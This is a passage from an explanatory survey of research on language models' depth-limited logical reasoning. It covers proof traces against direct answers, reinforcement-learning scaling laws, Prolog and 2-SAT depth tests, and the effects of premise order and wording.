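| Pigeonhole | 51,000 | Pigeons that may sit only in certain holes | If pigeon 1 is in hole 1 or 3 and pigeon 2 is in hole 3, then both are in hole 2 or both are in hole 3: false |

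The last family comes from the pigeonhole principle, by which two pigeons must share a hole if there are more pigeons than holes. Such statements are a standard difficult test for proof systems because their proofs can be exponentially long.

For each statement, software searches for a proof, trying the options in a fixed order and backtracking at dead ends. The reasoning trace is the full record of this search, including the dead ends. If every option fails, the record ends with "failure".

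Tong and colleagues describe each family by its depth and breadth. Depth is the number of different proof states the search visits after the statement itself. For "if p then (p or q)", the search assumes p, tries to prove the left side of "p or q", and finds that it matches the assumption, so the depth is three. For "if p then (q or p)", the left side is a dead end and the search must go back and try the right side, so the depth is four. Proof depth in a Horn problem, by contrast, excludes dead ends.

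Breadth is the number of different statements of a given size. Statements that differ only in their variable names or in the order of the two sides of an "or" count as one. Full and Imply are broad and mostly shallow, like the round loaf in the paper's title. Or and Pigeonhole are narrow, and Pigeonhole is the deepest of the four.

### Traces and direct answers beyond the median length

Tong and colleagues trained models from the Qwen2.5-Coder, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families on statements whose proofs were no longer than the family's median, then tested them on statements with longer proofs. One version of each model learned to write the proof and then the answer, and the other learned to answer directly. Both versions did well on new statements with proof lengths in the training range.

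The table gives the average results on longer proofs for Qwen2.5-Coder, with 32 billion weights for the first three families and 7 billion for Pigeonhole.

| Family | Direct answer correct | Trace correct | Trace gave no answer | False statements in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 78.6% | 88.3% | 2.3% | 66.4% |
| Imply | 34.8% | 76.4% | 1.9% | 85.7% |
| Or | 100.0% | 96.6% | 3.0% | 61.3% |
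| Pigeonhole | 83.4% | 36.6% | 49.4% | 86.8% |

Traces work better than direct answers on the two broad families, but worse on the two narrow ones. On Pigeonhole, direct answers lead by up to 50 points. Gemma 3 and Llama 3 show the same reversal.

On Imply and Pigeonhole, always answering "false" (last column) would have scored better than either version of the model. On Imply, 99% of the training statements were true, so the direct-answer model learned to answer "true" and kept doing so when most of the test statements were false. If true and false statements are given equal weight, the trace model's lead on Imply shrinks from 42 points to between 7 and 11. On Pigeonhole, the direct-answer model still scores 90.5% by this measure, so it was not just answering "false". The trace model scores between 34% and 59%, depending on which statements went unanswered.

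#### Why direct answers can do well on deep problems

A direct answer may not require a computation as deep as the search. Answering an Or statement only requires checking whether a name occurs in a list. The software may take dozens of steps to work through the list, but attention can check every position for a matching name at once.

A direct-answer model may have a separate shortcut for pigeonhole statements. All 51,000 come from 36 sets of conditions, each written with every possible arrangement of brackets. The arrangement can change how long the search takes but not whether the statement is true. If versions of the same conditions fall on both sides of the median, the model could recognise the conditions and repeat the answer from training. The comparison does not rule this out, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot separate the effects of depth and breadth from those of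 syntax, vocabulary, text length and search procedure.

Randomly generated Horn problems allow fewer such shortcuts. On these problems, Vompa and Tammet found that increasing proof depth alone lowered accuracy by about 25 points when models answered directly, but by only 3 when they wrote out a trace.

#### Traces that never end

Almost half of the Pigeonhole traces reached the 32,000-token limit without an answer. In one example, the model reproduced the correct search for several thousand tokens, then numbered a proof state 100 instead of 59. Its search then diverged from the correct one and never finished, although the correct trace would have fitted well within the limit.

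Wrong answers were slightly less common with traces, at 14% of all Pigeonhole statements compared with 17% for direct answers. But only about half of the traces reached an answer, and roughly 72% of those answers were correct. Traces that never end therefore account for most of the accuracy gap, though probably not all.

A correct answer also did not guarantee a correct trace. Tong and colleagues used Lean to check 100 traces per family from models with 7 billion weights. On Imply, 59 answers were right, but only 23 came with a fully correct trace. When the model answered "true", it gave a valid proof in 32 of 32 cases on Or, 19 of 29 on Full, 1 of 37 on Imply and none of 15 on Pigeonhole.

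Models trained on proofs also learn from far more text than models trained only on answers. To test whether this explains their advantage, the researchers continued training two copies of each proof-trained model. One copy learned to answer directly and the other kept writing proofs, with about the same number of additional graded tokens. The copies that wrote proofs were still ahead on Full (a median of 82% against 69%) and Imply (57% against 30%), so having learned from proofs is not enough, and the model apparently has to write them when it answers.

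### A simpler model of the same reversal

Tong and colleagues studied transitive inference to find out whether the reversal was specific to PITA. Transitive inference is the step from "p implies q" and "q implies r" to "p implies r". Their version has B separate branches (the breadth), each a chain of D symbols (the depth).

Suppose one branch runs from A1 to A5 and another from B1 to B5. The network gets two symbols and has to determine whether the first leads to the second. The answer is "yes" for A1 and A4 and "no" for B1 and A4. The "no" examples always use two different branches, so the network only has to determine whether both symbols are in the same branch. The links stay the same throughout training and never appear in the input. The network stores them in its weights, so this does not test reasoning on problems given in context.

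The network is a decoder with one layer, one attention head, no position encodings and vectors of H entries. One version answers directly from the two symbols. In the other, a trace listing all the remaining symbols in the second symbol's branch comes before the answer. The network is trained on pairs up to a fixed distance apart and tested on pairs that are further apart.

| Type of answer | Accuracy on greater distances | Depth the network can learn | Breadth the network can learn |
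|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Falls as 1/B² | Grows as H | Grows as H² |
| With a trace | Does not depend on B | Grows as √H | Grows as H² |

The last two columns describe the largest task on which a network still does well in training. Handling chains twice as long takes vectors twice as wide with direct answers and four times as wide with traces.

Traces generalise here because of what the list contains. If training stops at a distance of 2, the pair A1 and A4 is new, and its full sequence is A1, A4, A1, A2, A3, A5. The training pair A1 and A3 gives the sequence A1, A3, A1, A2, A4, A5, which has the same symbols in another order and the same last symbol. A network without position encodings cannot tell the two sequences apart, so if it gets the training pair right, it also gets the new pair right. The argument holds only for the complete list, and traces that stopped as soon as they reached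 the first symbol generalised much worse. It also assumes the list is correct, so it does not cover the writing errors that ruined the Pigeonhole traces.

Long lists have a cost, because the trained network spreads its attention evenly and so works with the average of all the vectors in the sequence. If the answer is "yes", the first symbol occurs twice in the sequence, and if it is "no", only once. In a sequence of L symbols, the extra copy makes up just 1/L of the average. Treating the vectors as random, Tong and colleagues show that the chance of a right answer is at most

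½ + √H / (2√2·L).

For H = 1,024 and L = 100, the bound is about 61%. To keep it the same for longer sequences, √H must grow in proportion to L. A real network processes the same vectors repeatedly and could do better than the bound, but depth grew roughly as √H in the experiments.

Direct answers fail for another reason. When there are more branches, a symbol has more possible "no" partners, and training on these pairs pushes the network's scores towards "no". Training on "yes" examples counteracts this for nearby pairs in the same branch, but not for distant pairs. Nearly all the errors were "no" answers to pairs whose correct answer was "yes".

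Tong and colleagues warn that this does not fully explain the large models' behaviour. On PITA, the large models failed on deep statements mainly because their traces never ended, whereas the small network failed because a long text diluted the relevant signal. The small network's results show that the same reversal can occur elsewhere, possibly for other reasons.

### Problems whose depth and logic can vary separately

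In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own reasoning and is rewarded for the result. Each question from their generator, ScaleLogic, contains a list of facts and rules and four statements, and the model has to pick the one statement that follows.

The generator works backwards:

1. It picks a conclusion and adds a rule that yields it, with premises that occur nowhere else.
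2. It does the same for the premises, and so on, until the proof has the intended depth. The last premises become facts.
3. It builds four such proofs and damages three of them, by removing a fact or rule or, in the richer levels, by inserting or deleting a "not".
4. It adds up to five irrelevant rules, shuffles everything and writes it out in English, with random five-letter strings as properties ("Alice is abcde").

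Each conclusion has only one possible proof, so it becomes unprovable if any piece of that proof is missing. Wang and colleagues checked the labels of 1,000 problems from each configuration with an automatic theorem prover and found no errors.

Each of the five levels of logic adds one kind of rule to those before it. The last two columns show the resources used for training.

| Level | New kind of rule | γ | Increase in training steps when depth doubles |
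|---|---|---|---|
| If … then | If Alice is a cat, she is a mammal | 1.05 | 2.1 times |
| And | If Alice has fur and a spine, she is a mammal | 1.67 | 3.2 times |
| Not | If Alice is a mammal, she is not a bird | 1.77 | 3.4 times |
| Or | If Alice is a pet, she is a cat or a dog | 2.11 | 4.3 times |
| For all | Anyone who is a cat is a mammal | 2.60 | 6.1 times |

The first two levels are Horn problems, but they are simpler in structure than the problems from random generators, where a statement can have several proofs and rules can form cycles. The "for all" level goes only slightly beyond propositional logic, because each problem mentions at most two people, so one could replace a rule about everyone with one rule for each person.

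### Training on the final answer alone

The main experiments used Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model with 4 billion weights. The model writes eight answers to each problem. An answer gets a reward of 1 if the final choice is right and in the required format, and 0 otherwise, whatever the reasoning looks like. Training then makes the text of an answer more or less likely according to its advantage,

(reward − average reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight rewards.

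If two of the eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, they provide no training signal.

For each level and several depths D, Wang and colleagues trained a separate model on problems of depths 1 to D. They recorded the number of training steps T that the model needed to reach 90% accuracy on new problems from the same range. The results closely follow a power law,

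T ∝ D^γ,

where γ depends on the level. Doubling the depth multiplies the number of steps by 2^γ, which is about 2 at the simplest level and 6 at the richest. With simple rules, for instance, the model needed 12 steps for depth 16 and 80 for depth 96. With "for all" rules, it needed 98 steps for depth 8 and 414 for depth 14.

These figures understate the computation needed, because deeper problems also make every step longer. Measured in computation, γ rises from 1.44 at the simplest level to 3.12 at the richest, so doubling the depth multiplies the computation by 2.7 and 8.7 respectively.

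When Wang and colleagues added empty phrases such as "and True" or "or False" to the simplest rules, γ stayed at about 1, so the extra words do not explain why γ increases from level to level. Rules with several premises seem to be harder because the model has to prove each premise. A model with 8 billion parameters gave the same order of levels, with slightly lower exponents. Most of the data points come from single training runs, and the richest level covers only depths 4 to 14. The researchers present the power law as a description of this range, not of all depths.

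#### Why easy problems help

The number of training steps needed depends considerably on the choice of training problems. At the "and" level, γ was 2.36 when every training problem had the full depth, 1.70 with an even mixture of depths, and 1.33 with a curriculum that started with easy problems and added deeper ones as accuracy improved. Doubling the depth therefore takes 5.1 times as many steps without easy problems and 2.5 times as many with the curriculum.

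*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. It analyses a one-layer transformer that is given two chains of n symbols and a starting symbol, and has to name the end of the chain that contains the starting symbol. The model can write any number of intermediate symbols, and the reward depends only on the end it reaches. At first the model is slightly biased towards moving forward, but it sometimes jumps to the other chain.

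If the starting symbol is near the end, moving forward clearly raises the chance of a reward. If it is far away, the model will almost certainly jump between chains before it arrives and is then equally likely to reach either end, so the reward contains almost no information about the individual steps. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that, with enough easy examples, the model learns to move forward in time that grows as n², and then also solves longer problems than it trained on. The proof requires all the other training examples to be hard, though this made no difference in experiments. Without easy examples, the model's behaviour barely changes even after a time that grows exponentially with n.

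They found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of arithmetic equations. On problems of difficulty 15, the model scored 52.9% after training on that difficulty alone, 96.2% after training on difficulties 1 to 15, and 91.6% after training on difficulties 1 to 10.

In the logic experiments, training without easy problems was slower but did not fail. Qwen3-4B could probably already carry out many of the steps, which would give it an advantage over the model in the theorem.

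### Success up to a multiple of the training depth

The power law describes how much training is needed to learn a given depth, but not how well a trained model performs at greater depths. Wang and colleagues tested this only at the "for all" level, so there is no corresponding result for purely propositional problems. They allowed answers four times as long as in training so that the length limit would not cut off otherwise correct reasoning.

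Models trained on deeper problems solved deeper new ones, but accuracy always fell eventually. For the two models trained to depths 12 and 14, accuracy approached the chance level of 25% at about three times the training depth.

A constant error rate would not easily explain such a steep fall. Suppose a model solves 80% of problems at its greatest training depth, and each step of the proof is equally likely to go wrong. At three times that depth it would still solve 0.8³, or about 51%. To fall to chance, the model must either make more mistakes per step in longer problems or do work that grows faster than the depth. The second possibility is realistic, because finding the right proof among four candidates may require more and more searching as the depth increases.

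Wang and colleagues conclude that language models' difficulties with long reasoning are not fundamental to the architecture and that better training and data could overcome them. Abulhair Saparov, the last author, had earlier led the graph-search study that concluded standard training would not teach transformers to search. The new results weaken that conclusion, because the model reached the target accuracy at every depth for which they report a training run, and the amount of training needed grew polynomially. Formal limits on what transformers can answer directly do not apply here, since these models write out their reasoning.

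But the drop at three times the training depth shows that the models had not learned a procedure that works at any depth. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that further training can raise the depth the models can handle. Anyone who needs greater depth has to train again, which costs more. All the models were transformers, so it is unknown whether a different architecture would change this.

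### Supervised training on the same problems

Wang and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce correct proofs. Both methods used "for all" problems up to depth 8 and about 200,000 training texts. In two further controls, they kept the reinforcement learning but gave rewards at random in one and only for the right format in the other.

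| Training of Qwen3-4B | New logic problems, depths 1–8 | Average of eight mathematics and science tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 49.4% |
| Supervised, on correct proofs | 97.3% | 24.1% |
| Reward for the right answer | 90.3% | 55.7% |
| Reward for the format | 37.4% | 49.4% |
| Random reward | 32.2% | 48.1% |

Supervised training gave the best results on the logic problems but badly damaged the model's other abilities. Accuracy on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, fell from 64.7% to 4.1%, whereas reinforcement learning, which rewarded right answers, raised it to 75.1%. The comparison used only one set-up for supervised training, with a learning rate ten times that for reinforcement learning. A gentler set-up might have done less harm. The comparison also did not include problems deeper than those in training, so it does not show which method generalises better to longer proofs.

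*CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) reports a similar comparison for abductive reasoning, which means finding the best explanation for a set of observations. Rewarding correct answers beat supervised training on every held-out task with Qwen3-4B, and on 9 of 11 with a 7-billion-parameter model.

Training on richer logic improved scores on other tests more. After about 100 steps, training on the simplest rules had raised the average score on the eight tests by 2.3 points, and training on the "for all" rules had raised it by 6.3. Training to depth 14 at the richest level raised the average by 10.7 points, to 60.1%. At the simplest level, the average levelled off at around 52%, even when training went to depth 96.

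#### Checking the individual steps

Rewarding a model for its final answer could teach it to guess well or to write plausible nonsense, so Wang and colleagues checked the reasoning of the model trained to depth 8. The model attempted 500 new problems four times each and gave 1,768 correct answers. The researchers extracted every statement the model asserted in those answers and used a theorem prover to test whether each one followed from the problem.

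| Correct answers only | Reward for the right answer | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Statements per answer | 50.5 | 6.6 |
| Statements that follow from the problem | 94.6% | 98.2% |
| Answers that explicitly derive the final choice | 96.5% | 97.7% |
| Final choices supported by earlier statements | 89.4% | 97.7% |

Most of the reasoning is sound, although nobody had graded it. But at 50 statements per answer, an error rate of 5.4% means that an average correct answer contains almost three unsupported statements. The model evidently recovers from many of its mistakes or does not depend on those statements. The audit covers only correct answers within the training range, so it does not show what goes wrong in deeper problems.

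### Why the two sets of results do not conflict

Both studies vary "depth" and use written reasoning, but they differ in almost everything else:

| | PITA | ScaleLogic |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is this formula always true? | Which of four statements follows? |
| Depth | States in a fixed search, including dead ends | Levels in the only possible proof |
| Written reasoning | A formal record that the model learns to reproduce | English text that the model develops itself |
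| Graded in training | Every token of the proof and answer | Only the final answer |
| Direct-answer models | Yes | No |
| Main measurement | Accuracy on longer proofs than in training | Cost of training for a given depth |

PITA's main results compare traces with direct answers when the training range stays fixed, while ScaleLogic's measure what it takes to extend that range. ScaleLogic has no direct-answer models, so it cannot show whether traces are better or worse than direct answers. In the one test where its models faced deeper problems than in training, they also eventually failed.

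The traces also differ in what they require of the model. A PITA model has to reproduce one particular search, including every dead end and the full proof state after each step. A numbering error can make it fail, and it isn't trained to recover from its own mistakes. A ScaleLogic model can skip steps, choose its own order and keep whatever habits lead to right answers, which may include correcting itself. Tong and colleagues note that their results may not apply to models that develop their own reasoning.

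Reinforcement learning may not explain the difference, however. It did not improve generalisation to problems from other generators in Vompa and Tammet's small networks, which had first been trained on fixed traces without general pretraining. A direct test would reward the model for correct final answers on Pigeonhole statements and check whether it finds a shorter way to reason or still fails to finish.

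## Tests of language models as released

Most companies do not publish their models' training data, so outside researchers cannot tell which depths, names or generators are new to a released model. They can only make problems unusually long, word them unusually, or generate them at random, so that the exact text is very unlikely to be in the training data. The model may still have trained on many similar problems. A high score therefore does not prove that a model generalises beyond its training, nor does a low score prove that it learned to solve short problems but failed to extend the method. The tests do measure how reliably a given model solves problems of a given size. In the main tests below, the models worked in text alone, without running code or calling a solver.

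### Prolog proofs up to depth 22

Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) ran the most recent test, reported in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, on eight models from early 2026. The problems are in Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of facts and rules. In Prolog, the worked example would have the rules "c :- a, b." and "a :- b." and the fact "b." They generated 100 programs at each even depth from 0 to 22, and each program has one provable and one unprovable query. The statements in these programs are about objects, as in "p(o1, o2)", so the model also has to keep track of which object is in which position.

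In other respects the problems are simpler than those from the RP and LP generators. Every statement that needs a rule has exactly one, there are no cycles, and a proof uses every rule in the program, so the model never has to choose between rules. Al-Negheimish and colleagues compare this to following a single chain. But the rules have about 2.3 premises on average, so the proof is a tree, and it grows steeply with depth (the figures are medians):

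| Depth | Rules | Statements to prove | Length of the problem in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 21 | 351 |
| 10 | 95 | 229 | 2,543 |
| 16 | 666 | 1,557 | 17,059 |
| 20 | 1,820 | 4,255 | 45,870 |
| 22 | 2,425 | 5,604 | 62,071 |

All eight models solved almost all the shallow problems, but most were close to chance beyond depth 10. GPT-5.5 did best, with accuracy that stayed high up to depth 16 and fell to 67% at depth 20. Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate up to depth 12, but its accuracy dropped sharply between depths 14 and 16 and was near 50% at depth 22.

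#### Why the wrong answers are mostly "no"

As the problems grew, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 increasingly answered that the query was unprovable, as did GPT-5.5 to a lesser extent. Al-Negheimish and colleagues suggest that the models effectively give up when a proof gets too long.

Small oversights would produce the same bias. A provable query here needs all its premises, so overlooking a single fact turns a "yes" into a "no", but it usually leaves an unprovable query unprovable. A model that checks all 4,255 statements of a proof at depth 20 and overlooks one in 6,000 would wrongly reject about half of the provable queries and still get nearly all the unprovable ones right, for a score of about 75%.

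The reasoning at depth 22 fits both explanations. When GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected a query, it typically started the proof correctly and then claimed that a fact in the program was missing. It correctly rejected 84 of the 100 unprovable queries, but named the missing fact in only 34 of them. OpenAI shows only a summary of the model's reasoning, so the full trace may have been better. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly rejected 97 of the 100 provable queries. It wrote fewer than 20,000 tokens on average, about a third of the length of the problem, so it cannot have written out most of the proofs in full. Giving up seems the better description of this model's behaviour.

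#### Token limits and problem length

Most models were limited to 64,000 output tokens, and the Qwen models to 82,000. A complete proof at depth 22 might not fit within these limits, but at depth 16, where Claude Opus 4.7 had already failed, the whole problem takes up only 17,000 tokens. The two Qwen3.5 models did run out of tokens, even at depth 10. The limit therefore explains some of their failures, but probably few of the stronger models' failures at moderate depths.

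Deeper problems are also longer, so Al-Negheimish and colleagues made a second set in which queries of different depths share the same program. They ran it on four open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and three Qwen models, whose average accuracy was:

| Depth | Program grows with depth | Same program of about 2,600 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 85.5% |
| 4 | 97.8% | 77.3% |
| 8 | 84.3% | 74.7% |
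| 10 | 69.8% | 68.3% |

Longer programs and greater depth both lower scores, at least for these four models. At depth 0, where the model only has to find one fact, scores are almost 14 points lower on longer programs. Among programs of the same length, scores fall another 17 points from depth 0 to depth 10.

### Satisfiability with more clauses and variables

A correct yes-or-no answer on a satisfiability test can be weak evidence of reasoning. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) used 2-SAT, where each clause joins at most two literals. Unlike 3-SAT, 2-SAT has fast general algorithms. The clause "not x, or y" means "if x then y", so a solver can follow chains of one-premise rules. A formula is unsatisfiable exactly when, through such chains, some variable implies its own negation and that negation implies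 the variable. For example, "if x then y", "if y then not x", "if not x then z" and "if z then x" cannot all hold.

One study tested seven open-weight models on formulas of 5 to 200 clauses. A model that answered "satisfiable" also had to give truth values that make every clause true. The table for the two strongest models shows results for the yes-or-no answer before the slash and for valid truth values after it.

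| Type of formula | Clauses | Qwen3-Next-80B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfiable cycle | 20 | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| Unsatisfiable cycle | 100 | 76.7% | 40.0% |
| Two groups joined by one clause | 20 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Two groups joined by one clause | 100 | 91.7% / 23.3% | 100% / 53.3% |
| Two groups joined by one clause | 200 | 93.3% / 16.7% | 73.3% / 23.3% |
| Variables tied to others | 50 | 98.3% / 8.3% | 100% / 8.3% |

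The formulas made of two groups have about as many variables as clauses, so the number of variables grows tenfold from 20 to 200 clauses. All of them are satisfiable, so a model can get the yes-or-no answer right by always answering "satisfiable". Llama-3.3-70B nearly did this, giving that answer for 88% of the unsatisfiable formulas. The sharp drop in valid truth values is much better evidence of what the models can work out. However, each figure comes from only ten formulas, each in six wordings, and answers cut off by the token limit count as wrong.

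A model could also score well on most random 3-SAT formulas without solving them, by judging the ratio of clauses to variables. Almost all of these formulas are satisfiable when the ratio is low, and almost none are when it is high, as *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) explains. The hardest formulas have about 4.26 clauses per variable, according to *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), and each extra variable doubles the number of possible assignments.

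Small problems of this kind are no longer difficult for leading models. Işık and Li tested GPT-5.2 on a sample of the propositional formulas they had used to test their own networks. Given four solved examples and medium reasoning effort, it found correct truth values for 99.5% of the formulas. Their specialised network needed ten or more attempts per formula to match that.

### Reasoning effort and richer logic

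Models that answer without writing out their reasoning fail on much smaller problems. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* tested six GPT models and two Qwen3.5 models on Horn problems, allowing only "yes" or "no" as an answer. Qwen3.5-27B got about 97% right with four rules and 54% with 32. With 32 rules, all eight models were within four percentage points of guessing on the standard wording. These problems contain irrelevant rules and the Prolog programs do not, so the two tests are not directly comparable. Still, GPT-5.5's success with hundreds of rules suggests that written reasoning makes a large difference.

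The same paper compares reasoning effort levels in GPT-5.4. The task was to identify which of two people was in front, given a description of a line of up to 1,024 people. Accuracy was 77.1% without reasoning, 97.7% with low effort and 99.9% with high effort. The task does not test long deduction, because the question is always about the two people at the ends, and a single sentence about either of them reveals the answer.

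*QMFOL* (2026) reports similar stability on a richer task, monadic first-order logic, in which each predicate describes a single object. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 with high effort did about as well at depth and width 20 as at 5. Qwen3.5-27B lost 9 points over the same range, and DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning lost 13.

On ScaleLogic, by contrast, all six models that Wang and colleagues tested did clearly worse as depth increased. They used only the richest level of logic, which includes "for all" rules, so their results do not show how released models' performance varies with the type of logic. The test had 30 problems at each even depth from 4 to 32. Each problem had four options, and each answer was limited to 65,536 tokens.

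| Model | Writes long reasoning first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | Near guessing by depth 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | No | Near guessing by depth 20 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (high effort), DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2.5 | Yes | Much worse beyond depth 12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Yes | Much worse beyond depth 12, but still above guessing at depth 32 |

At depth 28, only Qwen3.5-397B matched the 40% accuracy of the small Qwen3-4B model that Wang and colleagues trained on such problems. With 30 problems, 40% is 12 right answers, which guessing would reach about one time in 20. The comparison at that depth is therefore weak, but the decline in accuracy across all depths is clear.

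A proof of depth 20 may need 20 deductions in one test and 4,000 in another, so these results do not set a limit on the depth that language models in general can handle. Model size also does not reliably predict how well a model copes with more complex problems. In *Logical Phase Transitions* (2026), larger models did better on simple problems but did not consistently stay accurate up to higher levels of complexity than smaller models.

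### Search and nested formulas in earlier reasoning models

Two studies from 2025 examined the first generation of models trained to reason at length, and looked closely at their errors.

Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, began with an existing set of graph problems on which o3-mini scored 99% and DeepSeek-R1 96%. The problems had an average lookahead below 2, though they had looked hard because the graphs were large. The researchers then generated graphs with a lookahead of up to 800 and 2 to 16 branches at the start.

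Each graph appeared in two tasks. In one, the model had to find a whole path through a list of arrows. In the other, each arrow became a rule such as "If someone is inesam, then they are appddi", and the model had to name the next step of a proof. Accuracy on paths fell abruptly at a lookahead of roughly 100 to 200, or earlier with more branches. Accuracy on proofs collapsed at a lookahead of around 16 to 32, settling near 50% with two branches and near 25% with four, the same as random guessing. The full o3 model, tested on a few of the largest problems, did no better than guessing on proofs.

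R1 and o3-mini rarely reached their token limits, and they wrote less as the lookahead increased. Rameshkumar and colleagues read 40 of R1's failed traces on very large graphs. In 20 of them, R1 wrongly concluded that there was no path. It had overlooked a necessary arrow in the middle of the search in 15 of these and one of the branches at the start in the other 5. The remaining 20 traces ended in a wrong path. R1 had invented an arrow in 16 of these and overlooked one in 13. The steps after the first mistake were often correct. A year later, GPT-5.5's failures on Prolog looked much the same, though the proofs were far larger.

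Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, varied how deeply formulas were nested. The model had to pick which of four assignments of truth values made a propositional formula true. OpenAI's o1 was almost perfect at nesting depth 4. With 16 variables, it scored 73% at depth 8 and 35% at depth 12, where guessing gives 25%. With 8 variables, it scored slightly higher at the same depths, 80% and 43%. Nesting therefore affected accuracy much more than the number of variables did, although deeper formulas are also longer.

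Some of the errors were slips in copying one part of a formula. Others arose when models switched method on large formulas, trying to rule out options quickly and then guessing. Malek and colleagues point out that such shortcuts work only on small problems. They also think small errors accumulate over many steps.

### The order of the premises

The order of the rules in a Horn problem does not change its answer, but it strongly affected language models' performance in tests in 2024. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* by generating problems in the format of Zhang and colleagues and rearranging the rules of each one. Every query was provable, and an answer counted as correct only if the whole written proof was valid.

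The worked example from the first section lists "if A and B then C" before "if B then A". A solver that tries the rules in that order has to skip the first one and come back to it after proving A. If the rules are swapped, the solver can use each one when it reaches it. Chen and colleagues call the swapped order the forward order.

The table shows their results for proofs that need 12 rules, on problems with no irrelevant rules. "Mixed" means the order of the rules has no clear relation to the proof.

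| Model | Forward | Mixed | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5% | 82.0% | 84.0% |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0% | 65.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

Irrelevant rules made the effect larger. Inventing a fact was usually the most common error. Chen and colleagues explain that models tend to take the rules in the order given and make up a missing premise when the next rule does not apply. In the worked example, that would mean assuming A in order to use the first rule.

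They suggest that this preference for reading from left to right could come from the design of models that predict one token at a time or from patterns learned from human texts, or both. Their experiment cannot separate the two causes. Small networks wrote better traces on average without the causal mask inside the problem, which suggests that the design contributes.

#### Whether newer models still depend on order

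The order in which information was given still affected reasoning models from 2025. Rameshkumar and colleagues gave R1 and o3-mini unbranched chains of up to 1,536 steps. Both models failed on the long chains when the arrows were listed in random order, but were nearly perfect when they were listed in the order of the path. In *RiddleBench* (2025), shuffling a puzzle's clues lowered the score of QwQ 32B, another reasoning model, by 6.7 points on family relations and 3.7 on seating arrangements.

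In 2026, Es-sebbani and colleagues found that shuffling the clauses changed the accuracy of four open-weight reasoning models on every type of 2-SAT formula. Shuffling raised accuracy on formulas that tie variables to one another. The original order grouped related clauses, which seems to have led the models to settle on a wrong structure too early.

*Competence-Based Evaluation* reports that reshuffling the sentences changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. But the sentences were already in random order, so the test compares one random order with another and cannot detect an advantage for the forward order. The Prolog programs were also in random order throughout. It is therefore unclear how much GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 would gain from a convenient order on deep proofs.

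*Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes models whose hidden states depend on the order of the rules even when the models solve the problem.

### Names and wording

Unfamiliar names had a modest effect in the tests by Malek and colleagues. The model had to pick the negation of a formula from four options, and the names in the formula were single letters, words about films or random strings of 20 characters. At nesting depth 12, the average score over seven models was 66% with letters, 61% with film words and 57% with random strings. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 82% with both letters and random strings, and o1 did best with film words, although Malek and colleagues write that letters were always best and random strings always worst. Each setting had only 20 formulas, so many of the differences for single models could be due to chance.

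Some models abbreviated the random strings to single letters in their reasoning, which led to copying errors. This resembles the shortened names in small networks, although deliberate abbreviation is harmless if the model applies it consistently.

Wording matters more when it hides the logical structure. Es-sebbani and colleagues found similar accuracy with all six of their fixed templates, one of which might turn a clause into "either a is on the Blue team or b is on the Red team". Accuracy fell by about 25 points when a language model rewrote each clause as a short paragraph of a spy, heist or detective story. The tested models could still extract the clauses when asked to, so the stories still contained the information.

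Average accuracy can also hide how often a change of wording affects individual answers. *Competence-Based Evaluation* presented each Horn problem both as "If a and b, then c" and as "c holds whenever a and b hold". Each model's average accuracy differed by less than two points between the two wordings. Yet in 18% to 32% of the pairs, depending on the model, only one of the two answers was right. Some of these differences may be random, because the models sample their answers, but no model was given the same wording twice to measure how many.

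Reasoning removes much of this sensitivity to wording, except on the longest problems. Without reasoning, replacing "Amy is in front of Bob" with "Bob is behind Amy" in questions about people in a line lowered GPT-4.1's score by about 9 points and GPT-5's by about 11. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 scored 99.9% on the original wording and 99.4% on the mixed wording. With 2,048 people in the line, it scored 94% on the original wording and 65% on the mixed wording. The sentences to rewrite were chosen by a different method in the longest problems, so length may not be the only cause of that gap.

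### Open theorems and long mechanical deductions

Some failures that were typical a few years ago have largely disappeared. GPT-3.5-turbo almost never wrote a valid proof when given 12 rules in mixed order. In 2026, the four open-weight models in the Prolog test correctly answered 98% of the depth-4 problems, which have 9 rules and 26 facts in random order. That test grades only the answer, which is easier to get right than a proof. GPT-5.5 was still highly accurate at depth 16, whereas earlier benchmarks of this kind often stopped at depth 5.

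In October 2026, OpenAI released AI-generated proofs of open problems. The Xena Project reported in November 2026, in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. It may seem strange that AI can produce such proofs while a leading model cannot reliably apply a few thousand simple rules.

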